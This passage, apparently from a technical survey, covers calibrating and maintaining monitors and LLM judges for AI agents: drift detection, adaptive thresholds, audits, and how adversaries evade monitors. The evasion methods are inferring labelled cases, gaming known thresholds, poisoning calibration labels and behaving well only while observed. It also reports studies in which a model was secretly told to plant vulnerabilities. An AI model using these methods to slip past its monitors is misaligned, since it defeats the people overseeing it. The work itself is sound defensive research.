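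Li tests for such a move with a sequence of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it, before each re-scoring, on the gap having moved in a particular direction. The money $W$ then changes by

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\left(1+\lambda_t\,(g_0-g_t)\right),$$

where $g_t$ is the latest gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $g_0$ is its average under the original judge, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake. A second gambler bets in the opposite direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that a gambler ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. With five rating scales and two directions there are ten gamblers, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring continues.

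A parallel test monitors the product's scores. If the test on the anchors raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the method treats the judge as the cause. Otherwise, it treats the product as the cause.

Li tried this on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised most average scores by 2 to 7 points out of 100. The method had 900 items in which to detect the change.

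| Anchors with human labels | Re-scoring | Change detected, chatbot answers | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th item | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | every 8th item | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | every 5th item | 100% | 83% |

The method therefore used 200 human labels, all collected before monitoring began. The table doesn't show that the method needs that many, because Li changed the number of anchors and the frequency of re-scoring together. The set of 200 anchors provided about 180 re-scorings after the change, compared with 45 for the set of 50. Re-scoring 50 anchors more often might have worked nearly as well, and would have required more calls to the judge but no more human labels.

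A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test, because it lowered the product's scores and could set off the product alarm. With 200 anchors and an allowance of 300 items, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs, the product had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the right answer in those runs, because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. A team that gets this answer still has to check the product.

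The usual alternative is to repeat a significance test on recent scores after every new observation. This raised false alarms in 75% of runs on chatbot answers where nothing had changed.

Anchors can't detect every failure of a judge. If an updated product writes more persuasive wrong answers, the same judge will pass more of them, but its scores on the old anchors won't change. The anchors also become outdated if the team's standards change. In both cases, people must label recent outputs.

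### How many labels to keep for later

A team therefore needs a fixed set to check the judge and a supply of fresh labels to check everything else. About 50 fixed cases are enough to look for large changes at a planned update, and Li's 200 are a reasonable starting point for catching small, silent ones. The team shouldn't reuse the cases it tuned the rubric on, because they would favour the old judge.

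Fresh labels have to come from current traffic. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that checks short explanations of why a service recommends a title. Each week, people label about 300 explanations, including ones the judge passed, sent back for revision and rejected, with extra weight on newly added titles. The team recalibrates the judge if its agreement with people falls below the normal range of agreement between people. Agreement didn't fall that low during a large online trial, but the weekly reading repeatedly turned up kinds of mistakes that the agreement scores had not revealed. The acceptable range also widens when people disagree more, so the rule tests the judge less strictly on harder samples.

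The number of fresh labels needed depends on the change the team wants to catch. The team needs about 150 harmless sessions to have an 80% chance of noticing that false alarms have doubled from 5% to 10% of harmless sessions, with a 5% risk of reporting a rise when the rate hasn't changed. If harm is rare, people need to read only the 8 to 15 sessions that raise alarms.

Frequent checks need a stricter standard. A team that runs this test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false warning in a year. Lowering the chance of a false warning to 0.1% per check cuts the yearly chance to about 5%, but each check then needs about 340 harmless sessions.

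Some events should trigger a check immediately. A new judge version or scoring prompt requires re-scoring the fixed set, fine-tuning the monitored model requires retesting any probes, and a new type of user or task requires labels on that type. Whether to recalibrate after the check depends partly on the budget. *PromptOps* (2026) tested several ways of rewriting a judge's prompt after the incoming cases had changed. It found that recalibration could restore performance, but the best timing depended on the judge model and the budget.

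Misses are much harder to track. With the same 80% chance and 5% risk, a team needs about 29 harmful sessions to notice that the miss rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, and these are slow to find when harm is rare. Rerunning the monitor on stored incidents shows whether the monitor has changed, but not whether an updated agent now misbehaves in ways the monitor can't detect. To check that, the team has to stage new incidents with the updated agent.

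## Can a threshold be corrected while the system runs?

Instead of waiting for a scheduled check, a team can adjust its threshold after every session. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method for prediction intervals, and Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, extended it to decisions. For a monitor with threshold $q_t$, the update is

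$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if session $t$ raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With a 20% target and a step of 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.04 and a quiet session lowers it by 0.01. Here are ten invented sessions:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
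| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Alarm | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

The threshold ends at 0.75. A fixed threshold of 0.70 would have raised a fourth alarm, on session 10.

The proof that the alarm rate meets its target takes two lines. Adding up all $T$ updates gives $q_{T+1}-q_1=\eta\left(\sum e_t - T\alpha\right)$, and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

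$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.5, or 10 points, which is the gap between the observed 30% and the target of 20%. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range, because no session raises an alarm when the threshold is above 1 and every session does when it is below 0. With a step of 0.05, the gap is therefore at most $21/T$. After 2,100 sessions, the alarm rate is within 1 point of the target, however the scores vary.

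*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this guarantee is weaker than the one for exchangeable cases, because it covers only the average over the whole stream. Like the guarantees for fixed thresholds, it also doesn't ensure that the monitor catches any harm.

A larger step size makes the threshold adapt faster but also fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict how much share prices would vary from day to day, with intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, fixed intervals failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while adaptive ones still contained close to 90% of outcomes over two-year windows.

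### Which rate does the update track?

This method has two versions that look almost identical, but only the second needs labels. In the first, $e_t$ records whether the monitor raised an alarm, which the team always knows. In the second, $e_t$ records whether an action caused harm, so someone has to find out how each action turned out, and the team needs a supply of trusted labels for as long as the system runs.

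The first version suits a team that can review only a fixed share of sessions. When harm is rare, it also roughly controls the false-alarm rate, since nearly all sessions are harmless. But it doesn't adjust when harm becomes more common. If harmful sessions grow from 1% to 10% of traffic and the alarm rate stays at 5%, the monitor can catch at most half of them.

### What a label-free threshold absorbs

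Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, worked out how the label-free version responds when a fault raises the scores. If the scores jump by $\delta$ and stay there, the threshold eventually settles $\delta$ higher than it would have without the fault. By the same sum as before, this takes $\delta/\eta$ extra alarms, to within one. The alarm rate then returns to its target, even if the fault never goes away.

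With a step of 0.05, a lasting jump of one standard deviation causes 20 extra alarms. A team with 10,000 sessions a month and a 10% target expects about 1,000 alarms a month, so it could easily overlook the extra 20. In Atarmla's simulations, the formula gave the exact number of extra alarms in all 50 runs at each of six jump sizes.

A gradual rise is harder to notice. If scores climb by $c$ per session, the alarm rate rises by $c/\eta$ and stays there. A climb of 0.001 standard deviations per session raises it from 10% to 12%. After 8,000 sessions the scores are eight standard deviations higher, but the alarm rate is still 12%. The threshold fails to keep up only when the climb reaches $\eta(1-\alpha)$ per session, which is 0.045 here. Nearly every session then raises an alarm.

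A team can detect smaller rises in the alarm rate than it would expect from the usual formula for sampling error. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next alarm less likely, so the alarm rate varies less than it would if alarms were independent. For windows of 800 sessions, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 1.06 percentage points, but the true value is 0.40. Atarmla compared two detectors. The first was based on the usual formula and flagged windows with an alarm rate above 13.2%, while the second flagged windows above 12.0%. Neither raised a false flag in 40 simulated runs. When a fault added 1.6 percentage points to the alarm rate, the first detector caught it in 12% of runs and the second in all of them.

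However, no detector can distinguish a fault from harmless drift when both produce the same scores. Suppose a team must tolerate harmless drift of up to $v$ per session in either direction. If a fault raises scores by $2v$ per session while harmless drift lowers them by $v$, scores rise by $v$ per session, just as they would with no fault and upward drift of $v$. A detector that raises a false alarm in at most 5% of fault-free cases will therefore catch this fault at most 5% of the time, however large the fault eventually becomes.

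This is a worst case, since the harmless drift has to move in the opposite direction to the fault. A slower fault, of up to $v$ per session, looks like tolerated drift even without that coincidence, and an adversary could produce one on purpose. The result applies only to detectors that use nothing but the scores, so human labels can still distinguish the two cases. A sensible precaution is to record the threshold as well as the alarm rate, and to have people label a fresh sample whenever the threshold has moved by more than a set amount.

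### Adjusting an agent's caution after harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the second version to restrain an agent that is more capable than its overseers. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U(a)$. One action, the baseline $a_0$, is a cautious default such as doing nothing. Several weaker models score every action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

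$$\Delta(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)\right|$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(a)-\lambda\,\Delta(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. After each action, $\lambda$ changes by $\eta(\ell-\alpha)$, where $\ell$ is the harm done, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the target level of harm.

The penalty ignores the direction of the difference, so it also penalises an action that every overseer rates better than the baseline. The idea comes from earlier work on avoiding side effects, which treats any large departure from the default as risky.

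The guarantee requires that enough caution removes harm. This holds if the baseline is always harmless and every other action has a penalty above zero, because a large enough $\lambda$ then makes the system choose the baseline every time. If $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is a level of caution that prevents all harm and $\lambda_0$ is the starting level, the average harm over $T$ actions is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}}-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}.$$

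Better overseers lower $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, the $\lambda$ needed to prevent all harm. Suppose a harmful action has at most 0.7 more utility than the baseline. If its penalty is always at least 2, a $\lambda$ of 0.35 is enough. If the overseers barely notice the difference between the harmful action and the baseline, and the penalty can be as low as 0.1, $\lambda$ must be 7. With a step of 0.3, a starting $\lambda$ of zero and 300 actions, the possible excess over the target is 0.7 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second.

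### Did the weak overseers help?

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a low-effort, a medium-effort and a high-effort patch. On average, in half of the tasks it had secret instructions to put a security vulnerability in the high-effort patch. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch in ten separate calls, and each call included only four random files from the project as context. The low-effort patch was the baseline.

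The last column of the table shows how many tasks the system would have solved by choosing at random between the low-effort and high-effort patches, in proportions that give the same share of vulnerable patches. The researchers did not make this comparison.

| Target | Vulnerable patches deployed | Tasks solved | Tasks solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% | – |
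| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The share of vulnerable patches stayed close to the target or below it, as the theory predicts. But the method solved at most about four more tasks out of 300 than random choice would have. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the update rule, but only weak evidence that the overseers could recognise vulnerable patches. Always choosing the medium-effort patches would have been a harder baseline to beat than random choice, because those patches never contained planted vulnerabilities.

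The update also coped with a sudden change. In one test, the chance of secret instructions rose from 20% to 80% after 100 tasks and fell back after 200. With a 5% target, the share of vulnerable patches was 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8% in the three periods. With a majority vote of the overseers and a threshold refitted to all past outcomes, the share was 18.2% in the middle period.

The second benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of text adventures in which players can gain by behaving unethically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five specialised copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for problems such as harm and dishonesty. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% led to violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The average reward was 55.5 with the 15% target, about the same as the 54.0 without oversight, but fell to 39.5 with the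 5% target.

In the programming test, the researchers knew every outcome because they had planted the vulnerabilities. A team with a real agent would have to inspect every deployed patch except the baseline ones, which the method assumes are harmless. In a simpler version of the test with a 5% target, the system chose the baseline in two thirds of tasks, so people would have had to inspect only the other third.

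Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. It loosens the threshold after every harmless action and tightens it only after harm has occurred. If the agent keeps proposing harmful actions, the threshold loosens until some get through, so the team should expect harm at roughly the target rate.

### When outcomes arrive late

Reviewers may discover a vulnerability weeks after an agent introduced it, and by then the agent has taken many more actions at the old level of caution. Overman and Bayati show that if each outcome arrives within $D$ actions, the limit on average harm over $T$ actions rises by $D/T$. A delay of 200 actions could add 20 percentage points to the limit over the first 1,000 actions, but only 1 percentage point over 20,000.

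These figures assume that the team applies each outcome to the current setting as soon as it arrives. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) study a rule that instead applies each outcome to the setting that produced it. With a delay of ten steps, this rule creates ten separate sequences that take turns, and each must reach the right level without using the others' outcomes. With a step size of 0.005 and a 10% target, the largest possible gap from the target after 10,000 steps is 18 percentage points, compared with 1.8 without a delay. If the team updated the current setting instead, the delay would add only about 0.1 points to the 1.8-point limit. The setting can still overshoot, because the system makes several decisions before the team sees the effect of a correction (*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*,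 2026).

A delay also matters more when conditions change quickly. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, one series of errors had a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring steps and another had 0.85. For errors ten steps apart, the correlation is 0.90 in the first series but only 0.20 in the second. Outcomes that arrive ten steps late are therefore much less useful for estimating current conditions in the second series.

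Following up on every pending case can also take a lot of work. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) considers a team that can follow only $K$ cases at a time. The team picks cases at random and gives more weight to the outcomes it sees, to make up for those it misses. If outcomes take up to $d$ steps to arrive, the gap from the target over $T$ cases shrinks roughly in proportion to $(d/T)^{K/(K+1)}$. With 100,000 cases and delays of up to 100 steps, this quantity is 3.2% if the team follows one case at a time, 0.24% if it follows seven, and 0.1% if it follows all of them. Following about seven cases at a time therefore gives most of the benefit of following all of them, which could mean up to 101 at a time. The guaranteed gaps are several times larger than these figures because of constants in the formula.

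### When people check only a sample

If people check each action with probability $p$, the team can skip the update after unchecked actions and divide the step by $p$ after checked ones. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) developed this approach for robots that learn from an expert who is only sometimes available. The average harm still approaches the target, but each correction is larger. If people check one action in 20, a step of 0.05 becomes 1. To avoid such jumps, the team must use a smaller $\eta$, and the threshold then adapts at the pace of the labels, not of the actions.

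Updating the threshold continuously doesn't make labels more informative. With a target harm rate of 5% and 500 random checks among 10,000 actions, sampling error alone typically leaves the true rate about 1 percentage point from the target, which is also the standard error of a simple estimate from 500 random labels.

Sometimes people label only the cases that the system hands to them, and nobody checks its other decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this situation. It sends a random fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of $T$ cases to a person, which is 5% of 8,000 cases or 1% of a million. It then uses those labels to work out how well every possible threshold would have done.

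The method was tested on a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe and 13 risky categories. The classifier was trained only on ordinary prompts. It was 79% accurate on such prompts but 59% accurate on adversarial rewrites, which word harmful requests to evade safeguards. The method outputs a set of possible categories that is meant to include the right one. It used labels for about 5% of prompts, while adaptive conformal inference used labels for all of them. When both methods' sets included the right category equally often, those from adaptive conformal inference were somewhat smaller.

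The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. For 8,584 prompts and 32 possible thresholds, it allows the share of prompts with a correct set to be up to 23 percentage points below the chosen level. Reducing this gap to 5 points would take about 840,000 prompts and 8,900 labels.

### When a judge reports the outcomes

A team could avoid the need for ongoing labels by having a judge report whether each action caused harm. Overman and Bayati did this in the MACHIAVELLI games, where separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations. They show that random errors in the reports largely cancel out over time if they average zero. A consistent error doesn't cancel out, because the update holds the reported rate of harm, not the true rate, at the target. If a judge misses half of all harmful actions and never raises a false alarm, a 5% target lets 10% of actions cause harm.

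False reports of harm cause the opposite problem. The judge from the 200-transcript example wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions. With a target of 2%, the judge would flag too many sessions even if all of them were harmless, so the system would keep becoming more cautious until it chose the baseline almost every time.

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can translate its target into a rate of reported harm, as in the certification test by Feng and colleagues. For this judge, a true rate of 5% corresponds to a reported rate of 8.75%. But the judge's error rates may change with the level of caution. Greater caution removes the actions the overseers find suspicious, and the harmful actions that remain may be ones the judge also tends to miss. To find out, people have to label a random sample of the actions the system now takes.

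## What can an adversary gain by inferring the labelled set?

An adversary changes its behaviour to avoid detection. It may be a person who misuses an agent, or an agent with goals that its developers didn't intend. The more it knows about the labelled set, the better it can choose behaviour that the labels don't cover.

Whatever the adversary knows, it breaks the same assumption, that future harmful sessions are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Harmless users have no reason to change their behaviour, so a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of harmless sessions will usually keep doing so, but the miss rate can rise. In the 200-transcript example, the model missed 4 of 20 harmful sessions. If an adversary works out what those four had in common and always behaves that way, the model may miss nearly all of the adversary's sessions.

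### Knowing which kinds of cases people labelled

An adversary that knows only which kinds of sessions people labelled can avoid those kinds, and a small labelled set leaves it many others to choose from. If 20 yes/no features describe a session, there are about a million combinations, and 200 labelled sessions cover at most 0.02% of them. A monitor can generalise to unlabelled combinations, but nobody has checked how well it does so.

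Random labelling is slow to cover new kinds of session, because most labels repeat common kinds. Suppose traffic contains 10,000 kinds of session, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. After 200 random labels, kinds that nobody has labelled still make up about 57% of traffic. After 2,000 labels they make up 34%, and after 20,000 labels 12%. At that point, 12% of an ordinary user's sessions would be of unlabelled kinds, but an adversary who has inferred the labelled set can choose an unlabelled kind every time.

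Performance on unfamiliar cases can be very poor even without an adversary. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) sets a threshold on clean images and uses it to produce sets of possible labels for corrupted ones. The sets contain the right label for 84% of images with moderately altered brightness, but for only 5% of those with severely altered contrast. An adversary who could choose between these corruptions would choose the severe change in contrast.

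Deliberate evasion has worked in experiments, where Apollo found attacks that Claude Code's monitor missed. An adversary might also deduce such gaps from the kinds of cases in a gold set, but this seems to be only theoretical so far.

### Knowing the threshold

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, analyse what happens when people know the rule that judges them. A "Jury" publishes a rule $f$ that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each case. A "Contestant" with features $x$ can then change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses the $y$ that maximises

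$$f(y) - c(x,y).$$

The Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so it changes its features whenever the required change costs less than 2. In one example, a school selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, and parents respond by buying books that nobody reads.

The Jury knows the costs, so it can predict this response and raise the bar in advance. If each extra point of a score costs 1, a bar at $s$ accepts everyone who started above $s-2$, so the Jury should set the bar at $t+2$ to accept those who started above $t$. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) illustrates the drawback with a bar raised from 50 to 52. People who score 50 or 51 deserve to pass, but they now have to bear the cost of reaching 52.

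Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold is equivalent to raising the bar. Suppose scores for harmless sessions follow a normal distribution, and scores for harmful ones follow the same distribution shifted up by two standard deviations. A threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 64% of harmful sessions. If every adversary can lower its score by half a standard deviation, the threshold catches only 44%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount brings detection back to 64%, but raises the false-alarm rate to 12.6%. Honest people in the original game put in extra effort to clear a raised bar, but an agent's honest users don't adjust, so the team has to handle more false alarms instead.

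The team can calculate the new threshold from labels it collected before anyone tried to evade the monitor, if it knows how far adversaries can move their scores. The bound in Hardt and colleagues' proof requires about 400,000 labels to come within 10 points of the best possible accuracy with 95% confidence. Choosing one threshold should take far fewer labels in practice.

Hardt and colleagues also tested the method on real spam from a Brazilian social network, but modelled how the spammers would respond. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate of the spammers' costs was inaccurate.

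### Paying for a bounded adversary

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a gate that blocks an agent's harmful tool calls. The adversary knows the scoring function and the threshold. It can change what the judge sees by a limited amount, for example by inserting a fixed number of words, without changing the action itself. Let $\eta$ be the largest increase in the miss rate that such a change can cause at any threshold.

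Suppose a session has $H$ steps and the team wants at most a share $\delta$ of sessions to be unsafe. Without an adversary, it can calibrate the gate on labelled harmful actions so that the expected miss rate per step is at most $\delta/H$. An adversary could raise the share of unsafe sessions to as much as $\delta + H\eta$. The team can restore the original limit by calibrating to a stricter target,

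$$\frac{\delta}{H} - \eta.$$

For ten-step sessions with a 10% limit, the target without an adversary is 1% per step, which requires at least 99 labelled harmful actions. If $\eta$ is 0.5 percentage points, the target falls to 0.5% and the minimum rises to 199. If $\eta$ is 0.9 points, the minimum is 999. Once $\eta$ reaches 1 point, no number of labels is enough for this method, and the only safe setting blocks everything.

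Ray also considers a gate that must never miss a harmful action. Such a gate can allow only actions whose scores the adversary can't match. If disguised harmful actions can match the scores of 70% of harmless actions, the gate has to block at least that 70%, and if they can match every harmless score, it has to block every action.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 instructions from ordinary users and 35 from attackers, all from the AgentDojo benchmark. With a 5% limit on misses, the calibrated threshold for every judge blocked everything because the calibration sets were too small. Each set contained only 17 or 18 of the attackers' instructions, half of the total, and a 5% limit requires at least 19. With a 10% limit, the judge based on Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the attackers' instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

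A separate test showed how large $\eta$ can be. Ray added the same 16 tokens to the text the judges saw and kept the alarm threshold at 0.5. Misses rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges, and results for the other three were inconclusive. With these judges, the stricter target could work only if the team tolerated missing more than 20% of harmful steps, although the effect might be smaller at another threshold.

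An experiment like this gives only a lower limit on $\eta$, because a better attack may exist, and the guarantee requires a proven upper limit. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes the general approach, which is to bound how far any permitted change to an input can move its score. One way to obtain such a bound is to average the score over many copies of the input with random noise added. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, give a simple version. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the adversary can move the input by at most $r$, an average score of $p$ can fall no lower than

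$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r$ at half of $\sigma$, a score of 0.50 can't fall below 0.31.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) instead calibrates on deliberately altered cases. Most tests of these methods use images, where a small change is easy to define. A useful bound is probably much harder to prove for transcripts, since a few words can reverse a judge's verdict.

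### Knowing the labelled cases

An adversary that has the labelled cases and can run the monitor on them can work out the threshold, because the threshold is one of the monitor's scores for those cases. If the adversary can also influence how the monitor is trained, it can make the calibration results misleading.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, point out that someone who knows the calibration set could manipulate training so that a classifier behaves differently on those cases than on new ones, though they don't test this. For example, a monitor might give all 20 labelled harmful sessions a score above 0.9 and most other harmful sessions a low score. The team would set the threshold near 0.9 and expect to miss about 5% of harmful sessions, but would miss most of them, even though every label was correct.

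### Altering the labelled cases

An adversary that can alter labelled cases needs to change very few, because an alarm threshold usually depends on the few most extreme scores. With 100 harmless sessions and a 5% target for the expected false-alarm rate, the threshold is the fifth-highest score. If an adversary gets five high-scoring harmful sessions into this set with the label "harmless", the threshold rises to the lowest of those five scores, and the monitor no longer flags harmful sessions that score at or below it.

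The stricter rule, which limits the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, is easier to defeat. With 100 sessions, it uses the second-highest score as its threshold, so altering two sessions is enough. With 59 sessions, it uses the highest score, so altering one is enough. The false-alarm guarantee still holds after the tampering, and the team would see only a drop in false alarms, which it would welcome.

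A threshold set on harmful sessions is just as sensitive to a single wrong label. With 20 such sessions, the team can set the threshold just below the lowest score and expect to miss 4.8% of harmful sessions. If an adversary gets the lowest-scoring session relabelled as harmless, the threshold moves up to just below the next-lowest score, and the expected miss rate doubles to 9.5%.

Zargarbashi and colleagues show how to protect a threshold against a limited number of altered cases. The team considers every way in which an adversary could have changed up to $k$ cases, and uses the most cautious threshold that any of the possible original sets would give. For a limit $\alpha$ on the expected miss rate, this leads to a simple rule. If $m$ of the $n$ labelled harmful sessions score below the threshold, up to $m+k$ of the original ones might have done so, and the team needs

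$$\frac{m+k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The same adjustment works for a limit that holds with 95% confidence. For a 5% limit on misses, the smallest usable numbers of labelled harmful sessions are:

| Altered cases tolerated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected miss rate | 19 | 39 | 59 | 119 |
| 95% confidence | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 |

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier with 100 to 150 calibration images. The sets of possible labels were meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Changing one calibration label lowered the actual rate from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two lowered it to 85.9%. With the protected threshold, the rate stayed at 90%, but the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 for one changed label and 1.62 for two.

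Scholten and Günnemann use a different defence, which also covers cases that the adversary adds or deletes. They divide the calibration set into parts, set a threshold on each, and include a label in a prediction set only if enough parts vote for it. Changing one calibration label affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. With 1,000 calibration images in 22 parts, they could guarantee that over 93% of prediction sets would lose no labels if four cases were altered, and that over 87% would gain none if 15 were altered.

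The main drawback of this method is that every part must have enough cases to meet the error limit by itself. With 22 parts, a 10% limit requires at least 198 cases and a 5% limit requires 418. Those numbers are manageable for harmless sessions, but few teams will have 418 harmful ones. The proof that the voted sets contain the right label often enough also appears to treat the votes as independent, although they all concern the same image. The measured rate on unaltered data, 90.2%, is therefore more reassuring than the proof.

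These experiments show that a few altered labels can damage a calibrated classifier, but the researchers made those alterations themselves. Tampering with a deployed monitor's gold set appears to be a theoretical threat so far.

### Knowing when calibration takes place

An agent that knows when people are collecting labels can behave well until they stop. The labels will be correct, but they will describe only its good behaviour. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that a finite assessment can't bound what such a system does after observation ends, and demonstrates the problem in simulations. The threat depends on the agent recognising when it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's system card reports more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

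A team can make the timing harder to exploit by labelling real sessions chosen at random after they have ended. The agent can't treat those sessions differently, because nobody has chosen them while it is acting. This works only as long as the team keeps sampling.

### Secrecy and noise

Keeping the labels and the threshold secret is the easiest defence, but Hardt and colleagues warn that information can leak and that outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. An outsider who sees whether an alarm was raised learns at most one bit of information each time, and seven bits are enough to locate a threshold to within 1% of the range of scores. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions one such attempt, a public campaign in Germany that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the country's SCHUFA credit score.

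Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the increase in a rule's error rate when people have to guess the rule instead of knowing it. They found that it can be large for loans. Applicants change their details just enough to pass the rule as they understand it, so a small mistake about the boundary can affect many of them. The lender then rejects people it would have accepted if they had known the rule, including some who would have repaid.

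For a monitor, the same result is mostly a reason for secrecy. If only adversaries adjust their behaviour, the monitor catches the ones who misjudge the threshold, so the price of opacity is negative. But secrecy also makes adversaries somewhat harder to predict, because the team doesn't know what they believe about the threshold.

Random noise can make a known threshold less useful to an adversary. Suppose an adversary is willing to lower its score by up to 0.1 to get below a sharp threshold. If the chance of an alarm instead rises steadily over a range wider than 0.1, each small reduction lowers that chance too little to be worth the effort, except to an adversary with much more to gain. But alarms within that range are partly random, so the monitor makes more mistakes on ordinary sessions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies rules of this kind.

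A team can also add noise to the scores it releases, as the reusable holdout does. On 100 labels, changing one verdict moves a judge's agreement score by one percentage point. If the noise has a standard deviation of five points, an adversary would need about 190 readings of each of two scores to detect that difference reliably. Repeating a request reveals nothing more if the team stores its first noisy answer and returns it each time.

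### Fresh labels and random audits

Fresh labels are useful even if they don't stay secret. Labels collected after an adversary has settled on a method will include examples of it, so the team can recalibrate until the adversary changes methods again. When harm is rare, it is difficult to find enough examples in time. Adjusting the threshold after every outcome keeps the long-run rate on target even when an adversary chooses the sequence, but only for harm that someone detects and records.

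Random audits work even if the adversary knows the threshold, the labelled cases and the audit rate. After each session ends, the team sends it for human review with probability $p$, whatever its suspicion score. If reviewers always recognise harm, the chance that they find at least one of $m$ harmful sessions is

$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

At an audit rate of 1%, an adversary has an even chance of staying undetected through 69 harmful sessions and a 5% chance of lasting through 299. At a rate of 5%, those numbers fall to about 14 and 59. Audits are therefore suited to catching small, repeated harm. They can't prevent a single disaster, because the review happens afterwards and will probably cover some other session.

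Audits can also deter an adversary that has something to lose. If it gains $g$ from each harmful session that goes undetected and loses $L$ when reviewers find one, misbehaviour has a negative expected value once $pL$ exceeds $(1-p)g$, where $p$ is the audit rate. At an audit rate of 1%, the loss must be more than 99 times the gain.

Sampling high-scoring sessions more heavily finds more accidental failures for the same number of reviews, but an adversary whose sessions score low can evade it. A team could divide its reviews between this method and random audits. If it has 1,000 reviews a month for 100,000 sessions and reserves 200 for random audits, an adversary that always scores low faces an audit rate of 0.2%. The adversary would have an even chance of getting about 350 harmful sessions through before anyone found one.
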